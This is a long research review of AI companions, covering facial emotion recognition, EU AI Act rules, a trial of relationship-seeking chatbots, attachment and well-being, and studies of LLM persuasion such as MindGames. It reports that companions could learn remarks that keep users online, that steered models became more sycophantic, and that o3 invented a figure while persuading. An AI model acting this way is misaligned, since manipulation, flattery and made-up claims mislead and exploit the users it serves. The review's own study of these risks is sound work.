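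These scores are high partly because the task is narrow. HTNet had only three labels, positive, negative and surprise, and "negative" covers anger, fear and sadness, which call for quite different replies. Human coders had already found each micro-expression and marked its start and peak, whereas a companion would have to find it among hours of talking, chewing and blinking. The labels also depend partly on the face. CASME II's coders chose the emotion from the action units, the participant's own report and the content of the video they had watched, so a system can do well by learning the coders' rules.

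### How well faces match emotions

*From seeing to showing*, a review of research on how people produce expressions, traces the search for emotions in faces back to Darwin. Ekman later used cross-cultural studies to argue that people everywhere recognise facial expressions of happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, and suggested calling these the basic emotions.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examined the evidence on the same six emotions and concluded that facial movements do not map onto them dependably. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* summarises the standard they used. For a scowl to reveal anger, four things would have to hold:

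- reliability: people scowl whenever they are angry
- specificity: people rarely scowl when they are not angry
- generalisability: both of these hold across people, situations and cultures
- validity: independent evidence shows that the person really is angry

The researchers reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Waisman Center (2019), where one of them works. According to Barrett, angry people scowl about 25% of the time. At other times they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. People also scowl when they are concentrating. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives a higher figure, about 35%, for people in urban cultures, but that figure includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl.

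A calculation with partly invented numbers shows what this means for a companion. Suppose that a user is angry for 5% of the time they spend with it, and scowls for 5% of the rest. With Barrett's 25%, the probability that a scowling user is angry is

(0.25 × 0.05) / (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

Even with perfect measurement, a companion that took every scowl for anger would be wrong about four times in five and would miss three quarters of the cases of anger. If the user has just described being cheated by a landlord, and the probability of anger is already 50%, the same scowl raises it to 83%. The scowl multiplies the odds of anger by five in both cases, but the context from the conversation makes the second guess much more reliable. Barrett and colleagues' evidence is therefore strongest against systems that read faces in isolation.

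Le Mau and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied photographs of professional actors, who may be more expressive than ordinary people in laboratories. The actors were responding to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked each of 13 emotions, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial expressions that were even moderately reliable and specific. When another group rated the faces, their judgements changed depending on whether they also saw the scenario. Actors may deliberately avoid the obvious expression, so the photographs could show more variety than everyday life, but this probably doesn't explain all of the variety.

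A more moderate view is that only some emotions have a characteristic facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* puts anger and joy in this group and jealousy, envy and regret outside it, while pride and shame show more in the body than the face. If this is right, a camera would be least useful for some of the feelings people are most likely to bring to a companion, such as jealousy of a partner or regret about a quarrel.

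### What current products claim and measure

Some companies have accepted part of this criticism. Interhuman AI, a startup that sells video analysis to other developers, released a model in April 2026 that detects 12 "social signals", including hesitation, stress and scepticism. According to Interhuman AI's *Introducing Inter-1*, the model analyses video, audio and text together and gives a probability and a list of cues with each detection. In one example, it detects hesitation from a 3.2-second pause, tentative phrasing and a glance away. The model works best with one speaker in the frame. The company added live streaming in May.

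Interhuman AI's *The model that reads what words can't say* reports an average F1 score of 40.9% for Inter-1 on the company's own benchmark, compared with 36.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If precision and recall were equal, about six in ten of Inter-1's detections would be wrong, and it would miss about six in ten of the signals. Interhuman also found that general-purpose models often described only what a speaker said and overlooked broken eye contact or a change of posture. Newer general-purpose models may do better than those tested.

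The company stresses its lead on interest, scepticism, stress and uncertainty, the signals that trained annotators agree on least. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro averages more than ten points across the four, but it is 25 points for stress and only five to seven for the others. In this kind of work, experts and trained annotators decide the correct answers by watching the videos, so the score measures how often the model agrees with observers, who may be wrong about the speaker.

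Interhuman AI's *Signals API* offers a rapport rating that reflects "how acknowledged and at ease the other person feels". The company says it detects "signals, not feelings", but this rating is a claim about a feeling, and a developer who builds a companion with the API would probably treat it as one.

Other products put more effort into the face that the user sees. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) introduces an on-screen character who can listen, watch and speak at the same time, and whose face and voice come from a real actress. The first people to talk to Emma found it amazing and a little unsettling. Nuance Labs tested its model's timing on 1,785 questions from its own recordings of conversations. The model's reply times overlapped with the original speakers' by 89%, and the next closest system's by 35%, although the times for two competitors, GPT-Live and Gemini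 Live, include network delay. A system can time its replies well without estimating what the user feels. The "natural emotions" that the company advertises are Emma's own expressions, and it cites Le Mau and colleagues' study of actors to explain why it did not want stereotyped ones.

The Chinese robot maker UBTECH makes the boldest claim, about the U1, a series of humanoid companion robots it launched in June 2026. UBTECH (2026) reports more than 13,000 orders, at prices from 119,800 yuan, and says the robot's language model recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy. It names no test or dataset and does not explain what counts as a correct answer, so the accuracy figure means little. If nine in ten clips in a test were neutral, a system that always answered "neutral" would be 90% accurate. KrASIA's *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* also mentions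 more than 300 "composite micro-expressions", but these are movements of the robot's own face and do not involve reading the user's.

### Predicting behaviour without naming emotions

Bariach's essay suggests a way to avoid Barrett and colleagues' objection. If a furrowed brow is just a pattern that tends to precede certain outcomes, a companion does not need to determine whether it means anger. It could learn from recordings to use a user's face, voice and last few words to predict how likely they are to log off within the next minute.

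A company can check a prediction that a user will leave against its logs, but it has no record of whether the user was angry. Over many evenings, the system could also learn that a particular user scowls while reading and goes quiet before leaving, so differences between people would matter less. Interhuman plans to adapt its models to individuals in this way.

A pattern that predicts behaviour among young adults in one country may fail in another country or among older people, and the same person may behave differently at a desk and in bed. A company could count these wrong predictions and perhaps correct them. But researchers have rarely tested forecasts of how people will react, so it is unclear whether such predictions would be accurate enough to be useful.

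Accurately predicting what users will do from their faces would not justify a claim to know what they feel. Suppose two users usually log off within a minute of scowling. One is annoyed with the companion and the other has a headache. A scowl predicts logging off for both, but "Have I upset you?" suits only the first. A caring reply depends on knowing the difference, but keeping users online may not. A company could test several remarks at random on users who scowl and keep the one that most often delays their leaving.

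Companions could therefore manipulate people in the way Bariach worries about just by learning which remarks work after which expressions, even if they cannot read emotions from faces. His hope that companions will become more responsive depends more on their identifying emotions correctly.

### Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Biometric data is data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial movements, voice, heart rate or typing rhythm. It doesn't include the meaning of typed words, so these rules don't cover a text-only companion that infers sadness from what a user writes, however accurately it does so.

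Recital 44 of the EU's AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, raises serious concerns about the science behind emotion recognition, including limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These match three of Barrett and colleagues' four criteria. The act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2025, as the European Commission's *AI Act* sets out. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* notes an exception for medical and safety uses. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal in principle but classed as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

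The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do not classify language-based companions as high-risk in themselves, but one can become high-risk if its maker intends it to infer emotions from, for example, voice or video calls. In another of the Commission's examples, a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood counts even if only the wearer sees the results. A robot like the U1 would probably count too, if it were on sale in the EU and recognised emotions from faces or voices.

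Renaming the output does little to help a company. Under the draft guidelines, a system that finds an "angry attitude" is still recognising an emotion, so a companion that detects stress may still be covered by the rules despite Interhuman's distinction between signals and feelings. Predicting behaviour without naming an emotion may not be enough either, since the law also covers intentions. One of the Commission's examples is a police body camera that analyses posture, movement and faces to assess whether someone is likely to fight. A companion that infers from a user's face that they are about to leave looks fairly similar, though the guidelines do not discuss that case.

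Under the act, counting smiles is emotion recognition only if the system uses them to infer how someone feels. The act treats fatigue as a physical state, so a companion could detect from a user's eyes that they are exhausted without coming under its rules on emotion recognition, even if it then used that information to choose a remark that kept them awake.

These rules are only partly in force. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (Cobalt, *Digital omnibus on AI*). Those for emotion recognition now apply from 2 December 2027 (Paul, Weiss, *Next stop on the digital omnibus*). The guidelines on companions are still a draft, and European Partnership for Democracy expects the final version by the end of 2026 (*Intentionality Unlocked*). The act's separate ban on harmful manipulation already applies, whatever data a companion uses.

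Since 2 August 2026, operators of emotion recognition systems in the EU have had to tell people about them. According to the European Commission's transparency guidelines (2026), they must do so by the time people first encounter the system, for instance with a pop-up before a game that records the player's face. The notice does not have to give the reason for reading their emotions. Until December 2027, a company can therefore offer EU users a companion that reads emotions from their faces without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, as long as it tells them so and complies with other laws, including those on data protection.

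## What responsiveness is and what it does to users

Psychologists define responsiveness by what the recipient feels. They had studied it between people for decades before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. By this definition, an AI companion can misread its user's face and still be responsive if the user feels understood.

### What psychologists mean by responsiveness

Reis (2007), in *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, proposed "perceived partner responsiveness" as an idea that could connect the many separate theories in research on relationships. It is the degree to which a person believes that a partner understands, validates and cares for them. *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) describes how this belief forms:

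1. One person discloses something, such as a worry about work.
2. The partner responds.
3. The first person judges whether the response shows that the partner understood their thoughts, goals and needs, accepted their position as valid, and cared about their well-being.

In Reis and Phillip Shaver's 1988 model, many such exchanges build intimacy. According to *Spanish Adaptation of the Perceived Responsiveness and Insensitivity Scale* (2025), people who see their partner as responsive are also more likely to express gratitude, forgive, give support and handle conflict constructively.

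The person who disclosed makes the judgement in step 3, so it can be mistaken. Questionnaires on perceived responsiveness measure how responsive a reply feels, not whether it fits the person's needs. In the earlier example, a companion that called Tom rude might make Nadia feel very well understood, but she needed to hear that the email invitation could have got lost.

### Accuracy, warmth and agreement

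People easily confuse responsiveness with three other qualities: accuracy about the user, warmth and agreement. Suppose a user types, "Mum moves in with us next month. I should be happy." She is dreading it, feels ashamed of that, and would like to be able to say so. Each of these replies has one of the four qualities and lacks the others:

- **Accuracy:** "You're dreading it, and you're ashamed." The guess is right, but she may feel exposed by such a blunt diagnosis.
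- **Warmth:** "You're a wonderful person! Sending you a huge hug!" The reply ignores what she wrote.
- **Agreement:** "Yes, you should." This is curt, and it makes her dread harder to mention.
- **Responsiveness:** "Not everyone would be. How do you feel about it?" A simple program could send this to anyone who typed "I should be happy". The reply contains no guess about her, its tone is plain, and it questions her "should". But it gives her the opening she wanted, and she may well feel understood.

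ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, worked much like the program in the last example, using scripts to turn people's statements back into questions. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, recount that some people felt it understood them and asked for time alone with it. Modern chatbots give much more convincing replies. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* warns that when a reply seems to show theory of mind, users may take it as evidence that the system understands them.

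Validation is especially easy to mistake for agreement. A partner can accept that someone's anger makes sense and still think they have the facts wrong. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments about AI intimacy, found that both supporters and critics of AI companions complain that the systems agree too readily. One commenter valued a husband who disagrees with her because they can then discuss things.

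### The case for responsive companions

Supporters of AI companions can argue that if closeness depends on feeling understood, validated and cared for, a chatbot that produces those feelings should bring some of the same benefits as a close relationship. It is also available at any hour, and the user owes it nothing in return. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have already turned to it for help with their mental health, as have almost half of the users in severe psychological distress (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*).

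In one controlled experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, people who spent 15 minutes with a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-3 became less lonely. Their loneliness fell about as much as that of people who chatted online with a human, and significantly more than that of people who watched videos or did nothing. In a second study, participants talked to the chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness fell after each conversation, most of all on the first day. Both results compare how people felt just before and just after a conversation, so they do not show that anyone was less lonely a month later.

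There is also good evidence that people value the support they get from chatbots. Raters judged AI replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences more compassionate and responsive than human replies, including those of trained crisis-line workers. However, the raters were evaluating written replies and were not in a crisis. In another experiment, people felt better after disclosing something emotional, and the improvement was the same whether they thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person. A third experiment found that a chatbot reduced stress most when it validated people's feelings and also disclosed something about itself. This is a problem for designers because a chatbot has no past to disclose, and the version that reduces stress most would probably have to invent one.

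Companions may also help people practise for human contact. Students in one experiment worried less about the impression they were making when they talked to Replika than when they talked to a person. Some users say that a companion helped with their social anxiety, and one told interviewers that they now did things they had once been afraid to do. *Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026), based on 18 interviews, also found people using companions for "social rehearsal", though some risked relying on them too much and withdrawing from others. Researchers cannot establish from interviews whether the practice works. They would have to compare how people with and without a companion later got on with other people.

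Smith and colleagues also describe where companions fall short. In an experiment with 20-minute conversations, those with Replika had the most positive tone, but participants rated human partners as more responsive and likeable. Smith and colleagues suggest that attention means more when the other person could have withheld it. A chatbot also has no real needs, so users miss the benefits of looking after someone else. The novelty can fade quickly too. In one two-week study, new users spent 20 minutes with Replika on the first day but only about 10 minutes a day from the third day onwards, though they were recruited for research and may not have wanted a companion.

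### A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI

Kirk and colleagues, whose survey of British adults was discussed earlier, ran the most informative experiment on what happens after the first few conversations. They tested relationship-seeking, in which an AI system presents itself as a social being and tries to build a bond with the user. In the trial, a relationship-seeking AI joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived through things, gradually disclosed more about itself and showed an interest in the relationship.

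They varied this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, and trained a vector v that makes the first kind more likely when added to the activations and less likely when subtracted. During the trial, they changed the activations h at one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to

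h + λv

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at 1 it sought a relationship most strongly. Written instructions could have produced similar behaviour, but participants might have talked the model out of it. When simulated users asked for a different style, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, and steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

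The 3,534 participants belonged to two studies. In the main one, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% stayed to the end. The other 1,506 had one session and answered questions again about a month later. Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned the value of λ, whether participants discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the AI had access to summaries of earlier conversations.

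The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones over the four weeks. All differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (could be chance) |
| Perceived understanding: feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
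| Separation distress: sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Reliance: using its advice, or wishing to talk to it between sessions | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

The large difference in perceived understanding matters most for responsiveness. Participants rated statements such as "I felt that the AI really understands me", which is close to the first part of Reis's definition. The researchers had changed only the model's manner and given it no extra information about the participants.

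The summaries of earlier conversations gave the model information about the user, and participants clearly noticed. They rated how far the AI seemed to remember past conversations at 83.6 with the summaries and 33.0 without. But this personalisation had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI. Even among participants whose AI had no summaries, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the others. These results weaken the second premise of Bariach's argument, that inferring people's mental states makes a system more responsive, because users may get much of the feeling of responsiveness from a friendly manner alone. They do not refute it, since a summary of past chats is much cruder than a model that predicts how someone will take the next remark. These ratings also don't show whether personalisation makes an AI more persuasive.

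The trial also could not fully separate responsiveness from agreement. Some participants may have felt understood partly because the AI agreed with them more. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score, which measures its tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though participants never used settings that extreme.

### Liking and wanting

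Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure people get from something, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue with it. The two usually go together, but not always, as when someone keeps scrolling through a feed they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the AI. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, and also looked at whether participants intended to seek AI companionship.

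In the first conversation, participants found relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. About half of the drop came from relationship-seeking AI becoming less engaging, by 0.17 points per session, and the rest from relationship-avoiding AI becoming more engaging, by 0.19 points.

Separation distress, meanwhile, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking AI. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness about something ending. Participants also felt less understood by the AI over time. Perceived understanding fell by 1.70 points a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking AI. This decline makes the growing distress look less like the healthy deepening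 of attachment that can follow the early excitement of a human relationship.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the single-session group, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

The researchers also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. Over time, 23% wanted the AI more but liked it less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. Random changes in ratings may have put some people in this group. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. For every 23 people who talked to relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, as they often are with companions, it was one more for every 11.

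Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5) and fell at λ = 1, perhaps because the AI's displays of emotion and claims of experience became off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model had a λ of about 0.28, not far below the peak. Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, which overestimate how much people will like a friendly AI after a month.

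### Effects on well-being

Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' emotional or social health. They measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average benefit or harm unlikely.

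Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.53 points more than relationship-avoiding AI did, but the benefit shrank over the month. This fits the experiments in which 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness. A companion can reliably make someone feel better right after a conversation without improving how they feel in general.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed UK policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group did better and the emotional group did about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that talking to an AI about feelings took time people could have spent on something more beneficial, rather than harming them directly. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign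 people to the two studies.

The trial does not rule out benefits for especially lonely people. Its participants resembled the general population, many had no particular need for a companion, and they were paid to take part. They could not choose their companion's character or talk to it whenever they felt low. For the same reasons, the trial may have missed harm to vulnerable people or to those who spend several hours a day with a companion.

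### Disclosure and well-being among Character.AI users

Sharing personal things with other people usually helps a person feel better. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) examined whether this also holds for chatbots. The study surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 237 of them also donated their chat histories.

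Estimates of companionship use again varied widely with the measure. Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their favourite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' AI classifier labelled as companionship. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being on all three measures. More intense use of chatbots in general was associated with higher well-being in the two analyses based on survey answers, but not in the one based on chat histories. The intensity score counts feelings about the chatbots as well as time spent with them, so it may partly reflect a cheerful attitude.

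To study disclosure, the researchers estimated an equation whose relevant part, in the analysis based on people's main reason for use, is

W = 0.08D − 0.28C − 0.38CD

Among people who use chatbots for reasons other than companionship, each standard deviation increase in willingness to disclose personal things to chatbots goes with well-being 0.08 higher. Among those who mainly want companionship, it goes with well-being 0.30 lower. When willingness to disclose is one standard deviation below average, companionship users have slightly higher well-being than other users, by 0.10.

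This result is less robust than it looks. When Zhang and colleagues identified companionship users from their descriptions of their favourite chatbot, the effect of disclosure was much smaller and could have been due to chance. They could not estimate the effect from the chat histories.

More importantly, the study measured everything at about the same time, so it can show correlation but not cause. According to Stanford (2026), Zhang and Zhao suspect the result is partly due to chatbots being unable to share personal information in return, as people do. But people who feel worse may also have more to confide. In the donated chats, 60.8% of the highly disclosing conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state would probably report low well-being even if they had not told a chatbot about it.

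Kirk and colleagues' trial offers some indirect evidence on whether disclosing personal thoughts to an AI harms emotional health. Relationship-seeking AI made people slightly more comfortable sharing such thoughts, with no detectable effect on their emotional health. Emotional topics raised their comfort more, by 6.66 points, and left their emotional health only slightly worse than policy topics did. Disclosure was not the only difference between the two topic groups, but if it were very harmful over a month, the gap in emotional health would probably have been larger.

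Zhang and colleagues also tested whether companions make up for a lack of friends. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and they also had lower well-being. If companions made up for missing friends, the link between few close ties and low well-being should be weaker among users who sought companionship, but the researchers found no meaningful difference. Some of these users may have felt worse without a chatbot, but a single survey cannot show whether this is so.

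### Attachment and addiction

Feeling sad when conversations end is only one part of what psychologists mean by attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reports on a review in the journal Addictive Behaviors Reports by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They used a strict definition from attachment theory, under which a person has an attachment to someone who serves four functions:

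- The person wants to stay close to them.
- The person turns to them for comfort when distressed (a "safe haven").
- Their support gives the person the confidence to explore the world (a "secure base").
- Separation from them causes distress.

The reviewers looked at 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not show attachment in this sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough to count as addiction, which would involve losing control over use, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm.

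The review is probably better evidence about the quality of the research than about users. It covers only twelve studies, the reviewers do not claim the set is exhaustive, and they had lost the detailed records of their first search. Still, their complaint about loose terms applies to some widely reported findings. Silicon Canals describes a survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States in which at least a third reported some attachment-related behaviour towards a chatbot, but those behaviours included using polite language. About 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets, which is more telling.

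By the same standard, Kirk and colleagues measured only part of attachment. Their attachment questions covered sadness at separation and wanting to discuss problems with the AI, which is close to using it as a safe haven. None covered using it as a secure base. They did not test for addiction, and they describe the pattern of more wanting and less liking only as a sign that dependency may be forming.

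Other researchers think companions are unusually good at creating attachment. According to Harvard, Julian De Freitas calls them "hyper attachment objects" because they offer instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. De Freitas does not consider all attachment to companions harmful, and distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that can cause anxiety, for instance when a companion becomes inconsistent. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. Their grief is evidence of distress at losing a companion, but it does not by itself show that the companion was a secure base, since people also grieve for things that never were.

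Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. They base this on early clinical observations, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes Reddit posts by teenagers who say that chatbots are affecting their offline lives and that they have struggled to quit. Struggling to quit fits the reviewers' criteria much better than missing a chatbot does, but people who post about a problem are not typical users.

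*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can be casual enjoyment for one person, occasional reassurance for another and a main way of coping for a third. Counting hours cannot distinguish these uses, so researchers would need to ask survey respondents whether they have tried to cut down and failed, what they have given up to keep talking, and whom else they turn to when they are upset.

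## Whether modelling a person makes a system more persuasive

Someone who wants a friend to stop eating meat will probably choose an argument that suits the friend, such as animal welfare, the climate or how quick vegan meals are to cook. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* to explain why persuasion seems to require a model of the other person. Bariach's third premise extends this idea to machines: a system that infers people's mental states becomes better at changing what they believe or do. Zhou and colleagues' simulations seem to support this premise, since forecasts of a partner's reactions helped most in competitive situations.

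Moore and colleagues tested the idea with a game called MindGames, varying how much the persuader knew about the listener.

### The MindGames task

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals by text message. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, for nine effects in all. In a scenario about language models, the three things are safety and control, development speed, and public trust. The persuader wants the target to choose a particular proposal and knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five.

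The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and scores a proposal p by adding up its known effects:

U(p) = Σ v(a) × e(p, a)

Here v(a) is 1 if the target likes a, −1 if the target dislikes a and 0 otherwise. Similarly, e(p, a) is 1 if proposal p raises a, −1 if p lowers a and 0 otherwise. The target chooses the proposal with the highest score.

In Moore and colleagues' example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes development speed, safety and control, and switches to A after the persuader says that A will increase development speed and that C will reduce safety and control. If the persuader then adds that B will increase development speed and public trust, the target switches to B. The table shows how this works, using invented starting scores that fit the example.

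| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases development speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie, the first favourite wins) |
| C also reduces safety and control | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B also increases development speed and public trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

A persuader who says nothing loses to C, and one who says everything loses to B. Picking effects at random rarely works either. To win, the persuader has to reveal both of the helpful effects and neither of the two harmful ones. With n random picks, allowing repeats, the probability of doing so is

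(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

which is never higher than 7.5%, the value for six picks.

Moore and colleagues ran the game in two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the hidden condition, the persuader had to find this out by asking. Doing well in the hidden condition takes what they call planning theory of mind, which means understanding how beliefs and desires cause behaviour and using that to plan what to say. They contrast it with associative theory of mind, which consists of learned links between cues and behaviour. For example, a salesperson might notice that customers who mention their children tend to buy the safer car, and use this pattern without considering what those customers believe.

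### o3 against a bot and against people

In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. It changed its choice only when new information changed the scores, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned them, and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The persuaders were human participants and OpenAI's o3. The table shows how often they got the target to choose their proposal.

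| Target | Persuader | Mind hidden | Mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | Humans | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the bot's knowledge and preferences, but it won about two thirds of games when it was given that information. Humans did better than o3 when the information was hidden because they asked more questions (an average of 6.1 per game, compared with 4.7 for o3) and made fewer disclosures (2.5, compared with 5.3). In this game, an extra disclosure can undo a win. The human results come from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and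 colleagues, 2025), which found the same pattern with o1-preview, an older model. That model beat humans when the bot's knowledge and preferences were revealed (78% to 22%) and lost to them when they were hidden.

When the targets were people instead of a bot, o3's success rate in the hidden condition rose from 6% to 51%. Its lead over human persuaders in that condition could be due to chance, since o3 played only 43 games and humans only 44. In the revealed condition, its lead was statistically significant. In the hidden condition, o3 asked the human targets an average of only 0.4 questions per game and again revealed more information than human persuaders did.

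Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have chosen given the same information as the human targets. In the hidden condition, it would have accepted o3's proposal in only 2% of games, so most of o3's wins must have come from means that do not work on the bot. Part of the difference comes from how ties were handled. When proposals tied, the bot always kept its first favourite, but people could accept o3's proposal without being worse off. o3 also argued about what people should value. In one conversation about ocean energy, it told the target that 2% of a project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, although the game's information contained no such figure.

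In the second experiment, human targets never picked a worse option, by the assigned values, than the bot would have picked, and in 19% of the games they picked a better one, so it would be wrong to conclude that o3 tricked people into bad choices. Many games had an outcome that suited both sides better than the target's first choice, and people were more willing than the bot to move to it.

The 94% in the third experiment comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded more than 70% of o3's games there because the target's first choice did not match the values estimated from the survey. When they relaxed this rule, the difference between the hidden and revealed conditions could have been due to chance. o3's lead over humans in the revealed condition remained with or without the change.

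### Finding out what someone wants, and using it

The experiments with people show that a system can persuade without having planning theory of mind, or at least without using it. This weakens one argument for the third premise, since a chatbot's success at changing minds is not evidence that it understands them. Moore and colleagues also caution against concluding from o3's failure against the bot that it lacks a causal understanding of minds. It may have failed because it plans poorly over many steps, loses track of what it has learned, or expects a more cooperative partner.

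The first experiment also supports the third premise in one respect. The same model improved from 6% to 65% when it received an accurate description of the target's mind. It could work out which facts would change the target's choice, but failed to collect the information it needed to do so. The description helped much less against people with assigned values, and the improvement from 51% to 66% could be due to chance. People often say what they want without being asked, so less was hidden from the model in the hidden condition.

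Users of companions volunteer even more. Someone who has told a companion about their money worries, their mother and their fear of being alone has supplied much of the information that o3 failed to ask the bot for, and a memory feature can add this to every conversation. A model's weak planning theory of mind would therefore protect such users very little. However, a companion's notes on its user are incomplete, partly wrong and not limited to three values, unlike the game's description of the target.

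o3 dates from early 2025. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested newer models on a related task, in which the model has to give characters particular beliefs without talking them into anything. It can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects while they are or are not watching. One goal might be that Liam wrongly believes the clock is still in the cupboard, and harder ones involve what Liam believes that Ava believes. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Models and humans alike found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones.

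GPT-5 can therefore plan changes to what others believe, but this task leaves out the part that o3 failed at. The characters follow instructions and have no wishes of their own, and the model can work out what each character believes from what it has let that character see, so it never has to find anything out by asking.

GPT-5 still seems to have difficulty inferring beliefs from conversation. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, examples of similar past conversations and made it reason step by step about a listener's desires and beliefs. In annotated persuasive dialogues, it predicted beliefs 22.8% better than GPT-5 did, but desires only 1.2% better. Desire meant whether the listener was for, against or undecided about the proposal, while belief covered the listener's reasons, which a persuader would need to know to choose an argument.

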